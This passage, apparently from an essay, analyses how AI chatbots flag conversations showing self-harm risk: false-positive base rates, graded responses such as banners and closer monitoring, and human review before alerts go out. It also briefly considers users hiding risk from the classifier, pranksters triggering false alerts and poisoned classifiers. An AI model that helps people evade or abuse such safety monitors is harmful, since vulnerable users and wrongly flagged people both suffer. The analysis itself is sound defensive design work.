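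Three quarters of those conversations were risky, so the test is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use. Even if a system raised no false alarms on the 163 safe conversations, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.8%. At that rate, if 0.15% of conversations were risky, the system would raise about 13 false flags for each correct one. The published results also don't cover users who were trying to mislead the system. Reading whole conversations is likely to reduce ordinary misses, but its value against deliberate concealment is unknown, and it can't identify who is using the phone.

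**Graded responses** start mild and become stronger only if there is more evidence. Ash, for example, starts with a banner and temporary closer monitoring. If the first response is mild and reversible, a prankster gains less and a poisoned classifier does less damage. Users also have less reason to hide, and no other defence addresses this motive for evasion.

Reddit's crisis message was about as mild as a response can be, and people still used it to hurt others, which is a reason not to rely too much on mildness. A response that places little burden on the recipient can also be easy for an attacker to trigger. Mild responses work better when a stranger can't trigger them, or can do so only after someone has checked the report.

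The mild step also has to help users. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 89% of participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and nearly all of them approved. Yet these suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional. Participants whose chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. A single survey can't establish that the suggestion caused the contact, since people with close friends may bring them up and so prompt the chatbot to mention them. The association is still a reason to test first responses other than a helpline number.

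When the danger is immediate, each extra step in a graded response delays an alert that may be needed. A sensible design would let a clear statement of intent skip the early steps. Someone maliciously trying to trigger a false alert would target that exception, so a person should check such cases before an alert goes out, as OpenAI's reviewers already do.
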